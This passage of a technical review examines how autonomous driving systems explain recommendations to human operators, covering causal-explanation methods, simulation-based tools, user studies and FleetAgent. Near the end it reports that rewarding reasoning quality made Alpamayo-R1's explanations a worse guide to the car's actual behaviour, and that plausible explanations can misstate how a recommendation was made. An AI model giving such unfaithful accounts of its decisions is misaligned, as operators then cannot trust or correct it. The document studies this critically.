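| Sampled MeanRESP | κ × η × υ × β × (2^β + χ) | Some or all causes, with estimated scores |
| Beam search | Expands at most m states at each of h steps | Influential future states |

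The term 2^(2SA) is already about 10^18 for ten states and three actions, and the bound for exact MeanRESP is about 10^17 for eight variables with ten values each. Nashed and colleagues call their bounds very loose, because most states in a real problem can't reach most others and the software can discard irrelevant variables. Even so, an exact analysis of a large problem would take longer than any operator could wait.

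The sampled version searches only within limits set by the designer. It tries κ candidate sets, η witness sets, υ settings of each witness and χ alternative values, with at most β variables in a witness. With κ at 8, β at 2 and the other three at 10, the bound falls to 22,400. In laptop tests with a simulated lunar lander, the exact version became far slower as the number of state variables rose to eight, while the sampled version remained fast and accurate.

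Sampling can miss real causes, but it never reports a false one, because it counts a candidate only after finding a change that meets the definition. The chance of missing a cause with score ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)^n. With 100 samples, this bound is about 0.6% for a score of 0.05 and 37% for a score of 0.01. Sampling can therefore easily miss a fact that matters only in a rare combination, even though that fact could be the important one in traffic.

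Beam search keeps only the m most influential future states at each step. It measures influence by the share of the current state's value that a future state accounts for, so the states it finds may not satisfy the definition of a cause.

### Which explanations people preferred

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with a simulated car on a highway. In the first, 189 people in the United States and Canada watched three clips. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four explanations came from the causal framework, one for each kind of cause. The other three came from earlier methods that had no formal test of causation. One, by Elizalde and colleagues (2009), used the current state; another, by Khan, Poupart and Black, used rewards; and the third, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), used transition probabilities.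 All seven explanations had the form "The car … because …".

| Place | Method | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tie) | Causal framework | Current state |
| 1 (tie) | Causal framework | Future states |
| 3 | Elizalde and colleagues | Current state |
| 4 (tie) | Causal framework | Rewards |
| 4 (tie) | Causal framework | Transition probabilities |
| 6 | Khan, Poupart and Black | Rewards |
| 7 | Wang, Pynadath and Hill | Transition probabilities |

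Participants ranked the causal explanations above those from the earlier method wherever the two used the same kind of information. But they ranked the earlier method's state explanations above the causal explanations based on rewards and probabilities, so the kind of information seems to have mattered at least as much as the causal test. They gave lower rankings to the explanations that bear most directly on utility. This doesn't show that these explanations are worse for operators, because participants judged how well they could make sense of a manoeuvre, not whether to approve one.

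The causal explanations were also sometimes more complete. In one case, an earlier method gave only one reason for a move to the right, which was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Participants may have liked the extra facts regardless of how the software had selected them. A fairer test would compare explanations of equal length.

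The researchers also compared the four kinds of information directly, using the best rank that any explanation of each kind achieved, and found that state explanations ranked above future-state ones. But there were two state explanations and only one about future states, so the state explanations had two chances to rank highly. The tie for first place is therefore better evidence of how these two kinds compare.

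The second study had 199 participants. Some acted as passengers with no control over the car, and the others as drivers who could signal that they wanted to take over. Each participant watched eight clips, each with one explanation, and rated how the explanation affected their trust and understanding and whether it was necessary. The most common answer was "somewhat agree". Passengers and drivers differed significantly only in their ratings of future-state explanations.

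The drivers also said whether they would ask for control after seeing each kind of explanation. State explanations led to the fewest requests in every scenario, while reward explanations seemed to lead to the most. This result is the closest to an operator's decision, but the study didn't establish when taking over would have been right. More requests could mean that the reward explanations exposed bad priorities or that they made a sound manoeuvre look alarming.

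*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), by Madumal and colleagues, tested understanding more directly. It used structural causal models to explain learned policies to 120 participants and measured how well they could predict what the system would do. Participants predicted better with the causal explanations than with the baseline, but the explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. The method requires someone to supply the causal graph in advance, whereas Nashed and colleagues derive it from the planner's equations.

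### Causes of the recommendation and causes of the outcome

Suppose the operator approves the pass and an oncoming car has to brake hard. The operator could then ask why the system recommended passing, or why the other car had to brake hard. The causes of the recommendation are in the system's model, but the car braked because of events on the road. Nashed and colleagues write that their framework cannot explain why an action led to one outcome rather than another.

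A correct explanation of the recommendation can mislead the operator about the street if the model is wrong. Suppose the real risk of a hard stop is 15%, because a bend hides oncoming cars until late, but the system assumes 5% and recommends passing at once. At the real risk, the expected return is −3.5 for passing at once and −2.75 for waiting a minute first, so the operator should wait.

The system might explain its advice by saying, "Pass now, because the risk of a hard stop is only 5%. Above 7.5%, waiting would be better." This describes the calculation accurately, but an operator could easily take the 5% as a fact about the street and approve the pass with more confidence than before. It would be safer to say, "The system estimates the risk at 5%," and better still to add that the estimate doesn't account for the bend.

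The software can't add a bend to its explanation by itself if its model has no variable for bends, because there is nothing to intervene on. Exact and sampled searches would both miss the bend. They would also miss anything the designer puts in the context. If a company treats its weights as fixed, no explanation will identify them as the cause of a recommendation, even when a small change in one weight would reverse that recommendation.

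Something can also cause the recommendation without causing the obstruction. For example, the software might treat a van as parked if its hazard lights are flashing, and otherwise as part of a queue. Switching off the lights in the model would change the recommendation from passing to waiting, so the lights are a cause of the recommendation, but switching them off in the street would not move the van. An operator who is told that the lights caused the recommendation, and who can see a queue of cars in front of the van with their hazard lights on too, would know that the system had probably misread the scene.

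Explaining an outcome requires a causal model of the world. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) models a series of decisions as it unfolded and examines how different actions would have changed the result. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) uses a similar model because a standard Markov decision process can't be used to answer such counterfactual questions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defines policies within a causal model of the environment, rather than modelling the planner's own calculation.

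Probabilities alone are not enough to determine whether a different action would have prevented an outcome. Suppose the risk of a hard stop is 5% for a quick pass and 4% for a slow one, and an investigator wants to know whether a slow pass would have prevented a hard stop that followed a quick one. If every driver who brakes hard for a slow pass would also brake hard for a quick one, a slow pass would have prevented only a fifth of these stops. If different drivers brake hard in the two cases, it would have prevented all of them. Both possibilities fit the same two percentages, so the investigator needs further evidence or an assumption about how drivers behave.

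*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adds random changes to a learned policy's actions and observes the effect on its total reward. The method uses these results to learn a simpler causal model of why the policy succeeds or fails. This could show engineers where a driving policy is weak, but it doesn't explain why the policy chose a particular action.

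*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents algorithms that find causes of safety violations, including some in an F-16 autopilot simulator. It leaves for future work systems that still have a choice of actions and systems that can't observe everything around them. A robotaxi behind a van has both features, since it can pass or wait and can't see past the bend.

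Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) take another approach in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, using simulated traffic to find and rank the causes behind decisions. A simulator that has no information about the bend would still make passing look safer than it is.

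## Explaining a decision by simulating alternatives in traffic

In the delivery van example, the risk of a hard stop is a fixed 5%. On a real street, the risk would depend partly on what the robotaxi does. If the car edges out from behind the van, an oncoming driver might slow down to let it through, speed up to get past first, or fail to notice it. To predict what would happen if the car acted differently, a system also has to predict how everyone nearby would respond.

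Replaying a recording with only one vehicle's path changed can give the wrong result. Suppose a robotaxi waited behind the van, and an oncoming car passed four seconds later at a steady 50 km/h. If an analyst moves the robotaxi into the oncoming lane but keeps the other car's recorded path, the two collide. The other driver would probably have seen the robotaxi and braked, perhaps only gently, so the replay shows a crash where there might have been only a short delay. A simulator can avoid this mistake if it models how other drivers behave.

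A structural causal model could include these responses too, but it would need equations for every road user. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a model would be hard to keep readable, could grow too large to use, and might need frequent recalculation as the traffic changed. The paper's method, CEMA, instead uses a simulator to generate possible futures. CEMA followed the same group's 2022 system, which explains the decisions of one particular planner.

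### Turning a planner's search into sentences

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier system, XAVI, which explains the choices of a motion planner called IGP2. Engineers can read every step of IGP2's calculation. The planner first estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading, assuming that drivers act rationally. For example, a car that cuts into the right-hand lane and brakes before a junction is probably about to turn right. The planner then simulates plans for its own car. In each simulation, it picks a destination and a route for every other vehicle, choosing probable ones more often, and scores the plan on journey time, comfort and collisions. The car follows the plan that scores best.

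XAVI reuses these simulations. The user names an alternative, such as going straight instead of changing lanes, and XAVI estimates how the journey would probably have ended and how much the car would have gained or lost on each part of the score. This gives a breakdown by goal, like the one for the parked van. XAVI also looks for the movements of other vehicles that best fit the planner's choice. Grammar rules then turn the results into a sentence.

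In one scenario, another car cuts in ahead of the self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car moves left. XAVI's explanation is that going straight would probably have taken longer, because the other car would probably change lanes and then exit right. The researchers ran this scenario and one other ten times each, with random starting positions and speeds, and compared the output with explanations written by the planner's developers. XAVI found the main reasons, as well as a possible collision from going straight when the two cars started close together.

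In the second scenario, the self-driving car turns right at a junction while a car on its left waits to turn left, and XAVI produced a misleading explanation. It was that if the self-driving car had gone straight on, it would not have reached its goal because the other car was turning left. But the goal lay to the right, so going straight on would have missed it whatever the other car did. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that the other car was not directly responsible. The grammar rules had used "because" to link a correct effect to a relevant vehicle without justification, which might lead an operator who believed the explanation to watch the wrong car.

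XAVI also describes causes only as whole manoeuvres. It gave a lane change followed by an exit as the cause of both a slowdown and a possible collision, although the braking mattered for the slowdown and the sudden lane change for the collision. If the planner predicts only one route for a vehicle, XAVI's measure of that vehicle's influence is zero, even if the vehicle is blocking the road. The researchers suggest planning again with each vehicle removed in turn, which would be more reliable but might take much more computing.

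### CEMA step by step

CEMA can work with any simulator that generates plausible futures from a given moment, although its tests used IGP2 again. The group first posted it in 2023. It answers a passenger's question in six steps:

1. Take the question, such as "Why did you change lanes?", and record which vehicle, action and moment it refers to. The researchers did this by hand.
2. Roll the scene back to a moment before the action.
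3. Simulate many possible futures from that moment, 100 in most of the tests. For each future, record what every vehicle did, whether the car took the action in question, and how it scored on each goal.
4. Measure which factors go with the action across these futures.
5. Rank the factors by the strength of the association.
6. Put the highest-ranked factors into words.

The method follows a 2023 psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas. They propose that people pick causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors correlate with the outcome. A factor can therefore be a stronger or weaker cause, whereas formal definitions of actual cause only classify it as a cause or not.

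The planner may treat some movements of other cars as almost impossible. CEMA could not measure the effect of these movements if its simulations never included them, so it raises their probability. If another car has three possible routes with probabilities of 98%, 2% and 0%, CEMA's usual setting changes them to 83%, 9% and 8%. This helps CEMA find causes, but it gives rare movements far too much weight, so an average over the simulated futures is not an expected utility.

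### Purpose and mechanism

CEMA can explain an action by its purpose, which is what the car gains from it, such as a shorter journey, or by its mechanism, which is what triggered it, such as a car ahead slowing down. Explanations by mechanism can use features such as whether each vehicle accelerates, brakes or stops, whether it is faster or slower than the self-driving car, and which manoeuvre it performs.

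An example with invented numbers shows how the calculations differ. Suppose CEMA explains why a robotaxi passes a delivery van. In 100 simulated futures, the car passes the van in 50 and waits in the other 50.

| In the simulated future | Car passes (50 futures) | Car waits (50 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming lane is clear | 45 | 5 |
| Van stays parked | 40 | 25 |
| Cyclist is behind the car | 10 | 10 |
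| Average delay | 0.75 minutes | 4 minutes |

A clear lane is most strongly associated with passing, so it ranks first among the mechanisms. The van staying parked ranks second, and the cyclist makes no difference. CEMA calculates these rankings with logistic regression, a statistical method that predicts whether the car will take the action and gives each factor a weight. To identify the action's purpose, CEMA subtracts the average reward without the action from the average reward with it. Here, passing appears to save 3.25 minutes.

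That figure is probably too high. Suppose the lane is clear in 50 futures, where passing takes half a minute, and busy in the other 50, where the car needs three minutes to find a gap. Waiting for the van takes four minutes in either case. Passing saves 3.5 minutes in light traffic and one minute in heavy traffic, or 2.25 minutes on average. The simple comparison gives 3.25 because the car mostly passes when the lane is clear, so the futures in which it passes also tend to have lighter traffic.

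Gyevnar and colleagues model this comparison on randomised trials, but a planner chooses its actions to suit the traffic rather than at random. To estimate utility, a system could simulate both actions in the same traffic, but it would also have to weight the differences in the results and add them up. CEMA ranks the gains and losses without combining them, so a passenger can learn from it that changing lanes saves time, but not whether the time saved outweighs the other effects.

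### How reliably CEMA finds causes

The researchers tested CEMA by asking it several questions in each of four simulated scenarios: changing lanes, turning right, entering a roundabout and joining a queue through a gap left by another driver. For the lane change, CEMA's explanation was that the purpose was a shorter journey and the mechanism was the other car's braking, with the added detail that the other car was about to turn right. For the queue, its explanation was that stopping to give way would take longer, and that joining early was safe because the other driver had stopped.

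CEMA's answers agreed with the explanations written by IGP2's developers. Two of those developers also worked on CEMA, so a comparison with explanations by outside experts would be stronger evidence.

CEMA still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic to 20 vehicles in the lane-change scenario and 16 in two of the others. With 20 vehicles, it picked the relevant causes from 180 features, most of which had no influence on the car. It also found the main causes with far fewer than 100 simulated futures.

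In another test, the researchers made the simulator's predictions about other vehicles steadily worse. At the most extreme setting, the probabilities of the three routes would change from 98%, 2% and 0% to about a third each. The ranking of causes hardly changed. This stability is useful for finding out what the car responds to, because a car that avoids slow traffic will do so whether slow traffic is common or rare. But the utility of an action depends heavily on how likely each future is. CEMA could give the same explanation with a good forecast and a bad one, so a sensible explanation is not evidence that the forecast is accurate.

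Some answers in the sample dialogues are also too confident. When a passenger asks whether turning without stopping could have caused a collision, CEMA answers, "A collision would not have occurred." If no collision occurs in 100 simulated futures, the collision rate in the simulator could still be as high as about 3%. CEMA should instead tell an operator deciding whether to approve the turn how many simulations it ran and that no collision occurred in them.

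### What people thought of CEMA's explanations

The user study compared CEMA's explanations with ones written by people. In an online survey, 54 people in the United States watched overhead animations of driving scenarios and explained what the self-driving car did. The researchers selected 25 of the best explanations for each of CEMA's four scenarios and added five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated samples of these explanations from 1 to 5. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and were told that the car had generated them.

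The published coefficients imply these average ratings for participants who had never used automated driving:

| Were CEMA's explanations marked? | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Gyevnar and colleagues write that participants rated CEMA's explanations significantly higher when they were not marked, but their coefficients show the opposite. Without the marking, CEMA's explanations scored almost the same as those they were compared with. This is still a good result for CEMA, since the other explanations had been selected for their quality. But CEMA's small lead with the marking may reflect what people expect of a car's own explanation rather than the text itself.

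The researchers also asked nine questions about trust in self-driving cars. About half of the participants answered them before seeing any explanations, and the rest answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest difference was in whether people found the cars' decisions predictable, with averages of 3.10 in the first group and 3.33 in the second.

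The difference was statistically significant in the published analysis, but that analysis probably overstates the certainty because it did not account for each person answering nine related questions. Participants had also read a mixture of CEMA's and human explanations, so the study does not show that CEMA caused the gain. More trust also does not necessarily mean that people rely on the system more appropriately.

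### Switching off one driver's behaviour

CEMA explains a planner whose goals are known. In *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) apply simulation to recordings of ordinary traffic, where the drivers' goals are unknown. Their method first infers what each driver appeared to value at the moment of a decision, such as keeping a safe gap, driving faster or slower, staying in lane or avoiding a collision.

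The software simulates other actions the driver could have taken and scores each by how closely its outcome resembles what happened. An identical outcome scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the outcome becomes less similar. Linear regression then finds the weights on the driver's possible goals that best reproduce these scores. The researchers call these weights a reward profile. The method assumes that the driver did what they valued most, so a driver who braked to keep a safe gap should receive a high weight for safe gaps.

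The software then plans for that driver in both the recorded scene and a version where a second driver continues as before instead of performing a particular action, such as pulling out to overtake. If the first driver's best choice differs enough between the two versions, the second driver's action counts as a cause. An explanation might be that the second driver's overtaking made the first driver slow down because the first driver prioritized safety.

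The researchers tested the method on highD, which contains recordings from German motorways. They extracted 115 scenes in which two cars drove close together in one lane and other vehicles drove independently. The method found 83.5% of the true links between vehicles. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of reported links that are true, was 0.768. If both figures come from the same counts, about 29% of the links it reported were false. The method was much more precise than the group's earlier reward-based method, but another of their earlier methods had a higher F1 score.

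Howard and colleagues based the "true" links on the assumption that any two cars driving close together in the same lane influence each other, which they did not check with the drivers. The score also doesn't measure which driver influenced the other or whether the inferred motives were right.

The researchers illustrated the method, without scoring it, on two other German datasets, inD from intersections and exiD from motorway ramps. At one intersection, a car accelerates straight ahead while another turns right. If the second car goes straight in the simulation, the first slows down. On a ramp, a car merges without slowing because a driver already on the motorway has sped up. Without that acceleration, the merging car would have had to slow down or risk a collision.

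In one failed example, the software reported that one car had influenced another, which was probably correct. But a simulated car veered off the road in both versions, partly because the reward profile did not include lane following. The scoring used on highD would have counted this example as a success, so a good score does not guarantee that the simulated behaviour makes sense.

Inferred motives are also hard to check because different motives can fit the same choice. Suppose a driver slows from 30 to 20 metres per second after the car ahead brakes. The driver may want a bigger gap, or may want to drive slowly to look for an exit. If the car ahead had not braked, a driver who wanted a bigger gap might have kept their speed, but one looking for an exit would have slowed anyway. Whether the braking counts as a cause therefore depends on the motive the software infers, and one recorded decision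 may not distinguish the two motives.

Reward profiles are less necessary for explaining a robotaxi's recommendation, because the company can read the weights from its own software. They could be more useful for predicting or explaining what other drivers do. If an oncoming car brakes hard while a robotaxi passes a van, an investigator could simulate the scene without the pass. If the other driver would have braked anyway, perhaps for a pedestrian, approving the pass did not cause the braking.

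### How people explain a vehicle's behaviour

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied what people want from such explanations. They used the survey of 54 people described above, which covered 14 animated scenarios, each between 5 and 15 seconds long. In one, a car stops for pedestrians after turning a corner, and in another it brakes when a ball rolls into the road. Each person watched seven scenarios and answered four prompts for each:

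- Describe what the car did.
- Explain why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal.
- Explain what influenced it.
- Describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently.

Another 382 people rated the answers, excluding the plain descriptions. Each person judged 13 explanations of one scenario on their quality, how much they concerned the car's goals, and how much they concerned other road users or the road itself. Each of the 986 explanations received five to seven ratings.

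Explanations that raters judged to be more about the car's goals, desires or intentions also received higher ratings for quality and trustworthiness. Purpose predicted both better than any other feature. People also mentioned purposes without being asked, using phrases such as "in order to" in 38% of the plain descriptions. But 73% of the rated explanations combined at least two kinds of reason, so people do not seem to want purpose on its own. The same raters judged purpose and quality, so a good overall impression may have raised both ratings.

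The effect of the prompts is better evidence because the researchers set the prompts and each writer answered all four, so differences between writers are unlikely to explain it. Raters scored answers about purposes and answers about influences slightly higher, by about 0.1 each, than descriptions of changes to the scene. The advantage was even smaller when they rated whether an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, the question closest to an operator's task.

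Operators may still find comparisons useful. The prompt about purpose had people explain why the car acted as it did "over different actions", which meant comparing actions. The prompt that produced lower ratings had people change the scene instead. For example, "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" changes the scene, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" changes the action. Both are counterfactuals, but only the second shows why stopping was worthwhile.

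An explanation of utility has the same form as the second sentence because it compares the outcomes of the recommended action and an alternative. The study therefore supports stating the gain first and then the trigger, as in "Passing now should save about three minutes compared with waiting for the van, because the van is parked and the oncoming lane looks clear." The operator still needs to know what could reverse the recommendation, such as a higher risk of a hard stop, even if onlookers find such statements less satisfying.

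The ratings did not depend on whether the people writing the explanations believed a human or software was driving. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily explain both kinds of driver in terms of goals. However, the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the study did not test whether readers judge a purpose differently when they think a person is driving.

The researchers warn that explaining a vehicle's actions in terms of purpose can also draw attention away from its designers. "The car wanted to save time" suggests that the priority belongs to the car. An operator who reads "The company's settings treat a hard stop as equal to 20 minutes of delay" learns where the priority came from and whom to contact if it seems wrong.

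### What the simulator leaves out

Simulated alternatives are only as good as the simulator's model of other road users. XAVI's planner fixes the other vehicles' routes before each simulation, so its own car responds to them without affecting them. CEMA's tests used the same planner, and its published description doesn't mention other vehicles responding to the car either. This may be good enough to explain why the car changed lanes, which depends on how the traffic affected it. But much of the value of approving a pass depends on how the car will affect the traffic, and a simulation with fixed routes cannot show an oncoming driver slowing down to make room.

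A newer system can change what one vehicle does and simulate how the others respond. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a driving simulator. In up to ten rounds, the model can query the simulator about what would happen if a vehicle were absent or made a different manoeuvre, and it uses the results to write an explanation.

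The researchers tried five language models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Access to the simulator raised correctness ratings by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. A separate language model then used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. Simulator access improved its predictions of the goal for four of the five models, but worsened its predictions of the next action for three. The separate model also gave the correctness ratings, and no people took part. The comparison also favours the simulator because the researchers used the best-rated explanation from all the rounds with it, but gave each model only one attempt without it.

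The number of simulations matters more for measuring utility than for finding causes. In the delivery van example, passing at once is 0.25 points better than waiting a minute and then passing if necessary. If a system simulated both choices in 100 possible futures, its estimate of this difference would typically be off by about 0.54 points, more than twice the difference, because hard stops are rare and each one subtracts 20 points. The system would therefore often recommend the worse choice. Reducing the typical error to half the difference would take about 1,900 futures.

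Whether an operator could wait for that many depends on the computer. The published work on CEMA reports using a 12-core desktop PC, but not how long an explanation takes. If each simulation took a tenth of a second and the 12 cores shared the work perfectly, 100 futures with two choices each would take under 2 seconds, and 1,900 would take about 32. A robotaxi that has stopped safely might be able to wait that long. A drone with a low battery might not, although the system could run some simulations before contacting the operator.

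Designers must also choose how far back the simulation starts. To explain an action's purpose, CEMA starts just before the action. To explain its mechanisms, CEMA starts at the beginning of the car's previous action, so that earlier triggers can appear. In the lane-change scenario, this let it identify both the other car cutting in and the braking that followed. CEMA never goes back more than 5 seconds, so it could not explain that a robotaxi is behind a van because it chose this street three minutes earlier to avoid roadworks.

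Starting the simulations earlier creates a different problem, because fewer of them include the decision being explained. If they start five seconds before a robotaxi reaches a van, most include a decision about whether to pass it. If they start three minutes before, the car may take another street in 95 of 100 simulations, and the explanation would be based on the remaining five. Ships manoeuvre much more slowly than cars, so the right starting point for a ship could be many minutes before the decision.

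### From passengers to operators

CEMA's explanations are for passengers, who mostly ask about what the car has done or is doing. Operators have to judge an action before it happens, which makes part of the problem easier because the system can start simulating from the present instead of deciding how far back to go. It can simulate approval and refusal in the same traffic, then report the average difference in outcome and the circumstances in which approval would turn out worse. If most of the bad outcomes involved a car coming around a bend, the operator would know to check the bend before approving.

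Because a robotaxi may reject an approved manoeuvre, some simulations of what happens after approval should end with the car still waiting behind the van. CEMA simulates the car's manoeuvres but not a person's approval of them, so engineers would have to add the approval step.

The distinction between purpose and mechanism should be useful to operators too. An operator can learn from the purpose what the company's software is designed to gain, and from the mechanism what to check on the camera feed. But none of these studies tested this with operators. The participants were members of the public who watched short animations from above and rated sentences, with no recommendations to approve and no other vehicles waiting. Their preferences do not show which explanation would help an operator notice that the simulator had missed the bend.

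All of this evidence also comes from road traffic. A ship's officer might find it just as natural to explain another vessel's movements by its purpose, but none of these studies tested that. For a supervisor of several drones, the system would have to simulate the supervisor's choices as well as the drones' movements. It would simulate one future in which the supervisor gives the next minute to drone four, and another in which they give it to drone two.

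## Putting the explanation into words and on the screen

A breakdown by goal, a causal analysis or a batch of simulations produces a list of reasons, many of them numbers, but the operator gets a few words beside a video feed. Designers have to decide which reasons to keep, how to order and word them, and where and when to show them on the screen. Each choice can change what an operator believes about a recommendation, even if the numbers behind it stay the same.

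### From a list of reasons to a display

For the robotaxi behind the parked van, "Pass: saves eight minutes" and "Pass: crosses the centre line and is less safe than waiting" are both true, but an operator would probably approve the first more readily, so the display should include both the time saved and the risk. Operators get interrupted and may read only the first line, so that line should contain the action and whatever could make it a mistake.

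Wording conveys how confident the system is. "The oncoming lane is clear" presents a guess as a fact, while "The car detects no traffic for 80 metres" shows the operator what the car has measured and how far ahead that measurement extends.

The best place on the screen for a reason depends on how the operator would check it. For example, a line marking the range of the car's sensors belongs on the camera image. A reason for attending to drone four before drone two belongs in the list of drones, because drone four's own window would show only one of the two.

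Fixed rules can control when a message appears. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) model the software of a delivery drone that lands and parks itself if its engine fails. A rule then makes the drone send its coordinates to a human teammate. The researchers used a model checker, a program that examines every state the software can reach, to verify that parking always triggers the message. They did not test the system with users. Such a rule is dependable only in situations that a designer has foreseen.

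The drone also reports its progress as the share of steps completed, counting the choice of a plan as a step. If one route fails and the drone picks another, the display can show 40% before the drone has acted on the new plan. Archibald and colleagues cite a transparency standard, IEEE P7001, which calls for information that is honest, relevant to the causes of behaviour and meaningful to the person who receives it. The progress figure is honest, but a supervisor would naturally take it to mean distance or time.

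### Templates, grammars and language models

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[Action] saves [time] compared with [alternative], but [disadvantage]." A grammar, which XAVI and CEMA both use, combines phrases by rules. With either method, designers can inspect the possible sentences, translate them and train operators to read them quickly. Operators soon learn where in the sentence to find the part that changes.

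A template can express only what its designer anticipated. If someone is unloading a sofa from the van into the road, the operator may read "obstacle in lane". Mistakes also recur. XAVI's misleading "because", which attributed the missed goal to an unrelated car, would reappear whenever the same conditions did. But an engineer who found the mistake could fix it permanently by correcting the rule.

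A language model can describe the sofa and answer a follow-up question about it, but it can add a reason that isn't on the list. Given the breakdown for the parked van, it might write "Passing is safe and saves eight minutes", although passing is the least safe of the three options. Its mistakes are harder to find in testing because the same input can produce different sentences.

Designers can combine the methods. The calculation would choose and order the reasons, a language model would phrase them, and a separate program would check the text against the chosen reasons. That program should look for missing reasons as well as invented ones, since a sentence can leave out the safety disadvantage and still be true. For routine approvals, a template is probably enough. A language model is more useful in unusual scenes and in later reviews, where somebody has time to check the text.

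### What FleetAgent produces

FleetAgent, the system that gives robotaxis' plans an urgency score, uses a language model to write all its text. Peng and colleagues designed it for centres that monitor too many cars to stream video from all of them. Each car instead sends lines marking the lanes, road edges and crossings, the positions and predicted paths of nearby road users, and its own planned path. This takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera images.

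FleetAgent converts each line or path into a form that the language model can process and keeps those most relevant to the car's plan. The model then generates a narration of the scene, an explanation of the plan, an evaluation and an urgency score from 0 to 10. If this filtering removes a cyclist, the model has no data about that cyclist to use in its explanation.

A score of 0 means a safe and efficient plan, 5 a safe but inefficient one, and 10 an immediate safety problem. The researchers built a dataset of 12,754 training examples and 1,982 validation examples from recorded drives. Most of the plans are paths that human drivers took. To get bad plans, the researchers sorted human paths into 15 types and replaced some of them with a path of another type, such as accelerating instead of holding a steady speed. Another language model drafted the texts and scores, and people corrected them.

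| Measure | Same base model, given a text description | FleetAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text, rated by an evaluation model | 0.3056 | 0.3568 |
| Urgency scores that fail | 15.14% | 12.12% |
| Average response time | 8.6 s | 4.4 s |

An urgency score counts as a failure if it is below the human label or more than 2 points above it. Peng and colleagues report that text quality improved by a relative 16.8% and that the failure rate fell by a relative 19.9%, which is only 3 percentage points. FleetAgent had been trained on this dataset, while the base model had seen only a few examples from it. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

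A simpler comparison would be a program that always answers 0, so it never warns the operator. According to the published counts, 289 of the 1,982 validation examples, or 14.6%, have altered plans. If every human path were labeled 0 and every altered path were labeled higher, this program would fail 14.6% of the time. The real labels probably don't split this neatly, but FleetAgent's 12.12% failure rate may not be much better.

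The 4.4 seconds cover only the model's computing time for a single request. Sending the message over a public 5G network adds another 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 60 metres in that time, so the text would describe a situation the car has already left behind. The delay hardly matters for a robotaxi stopped behind a van. Peng and colleagues did not test operators and leave such studies to future work.

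The urgency score is a judgement about a plan, not an estimate of how much the operator's attention would help. Like a ranking of drones by danger, it can rank a robotaxi that will hit a kerb before anyone can help above one that an operator could free in ten seconds. The scale also has no unit, and a 10 is not necessarily worth twice as much as a 5, so a system can't subtract the value of the operator's time from the score.

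### Reasons that played no part

An explanation can be plausible without accurately describing how the AI produced its recommendation, and an operator who sees only the text may have no way to tell.

FleetAgent comments on plans that it did not make. In the altered plans, the car accelerates because the researchers' program picked a path of another type, so any explanation based on the traffic is wrong. FleetAgent's evaluation can still be right, because accelerating towards a stopped car is dangerous whatever produced the plan. FleetAgent could be useful as a second opinion, as long as operators don't mistake its text for an account of how the car chose its path. A company could reduce the risk of that mistake by having the car send its planner's scores along with the path.

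Some driving models generate both a path and the reasons for it. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and outputs a path for the next six seconds. The text, called a "chain of causation", links a driving decision to its causes.

To make training examples, annotators typically start from a moment half a second before a recorded car changes its behaviour. They list possible causes from the preceding two seconds, which prevents them from explaining the behaviour by something that happened later. They then watch the next six seconds, choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and write an explanation using only the causes they listed. Language models such as GPT-5 label most of the dataset's 700,000 video segments in a similar way.

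These rules exclude vague explanations such as "be cautious", but the annotators still have to infer why the car acted. If a driver slowed for a speed bump just as a pedestrian approached the kerb, an annotator might wrongly give the pedestrian as the reason.

NVIDIA then further trained a small version of the model with different rewards. Another model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference text. A program measured consistency by checking whether the path matched the behaviour described in the reasoning.

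| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the examples | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Added reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Added rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Added rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding good reasoning alone improved the text but made it a worse guide to what the car would do, which is a dangerous combination for an operator. The consistency reward corrected this, but consistency is weaker than faithfulness. If the text cites a pedestrian as the reason for stopping and the car actually stops because of a red light, the program still counts the two as consistent.

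### Testing the reasons by changing them

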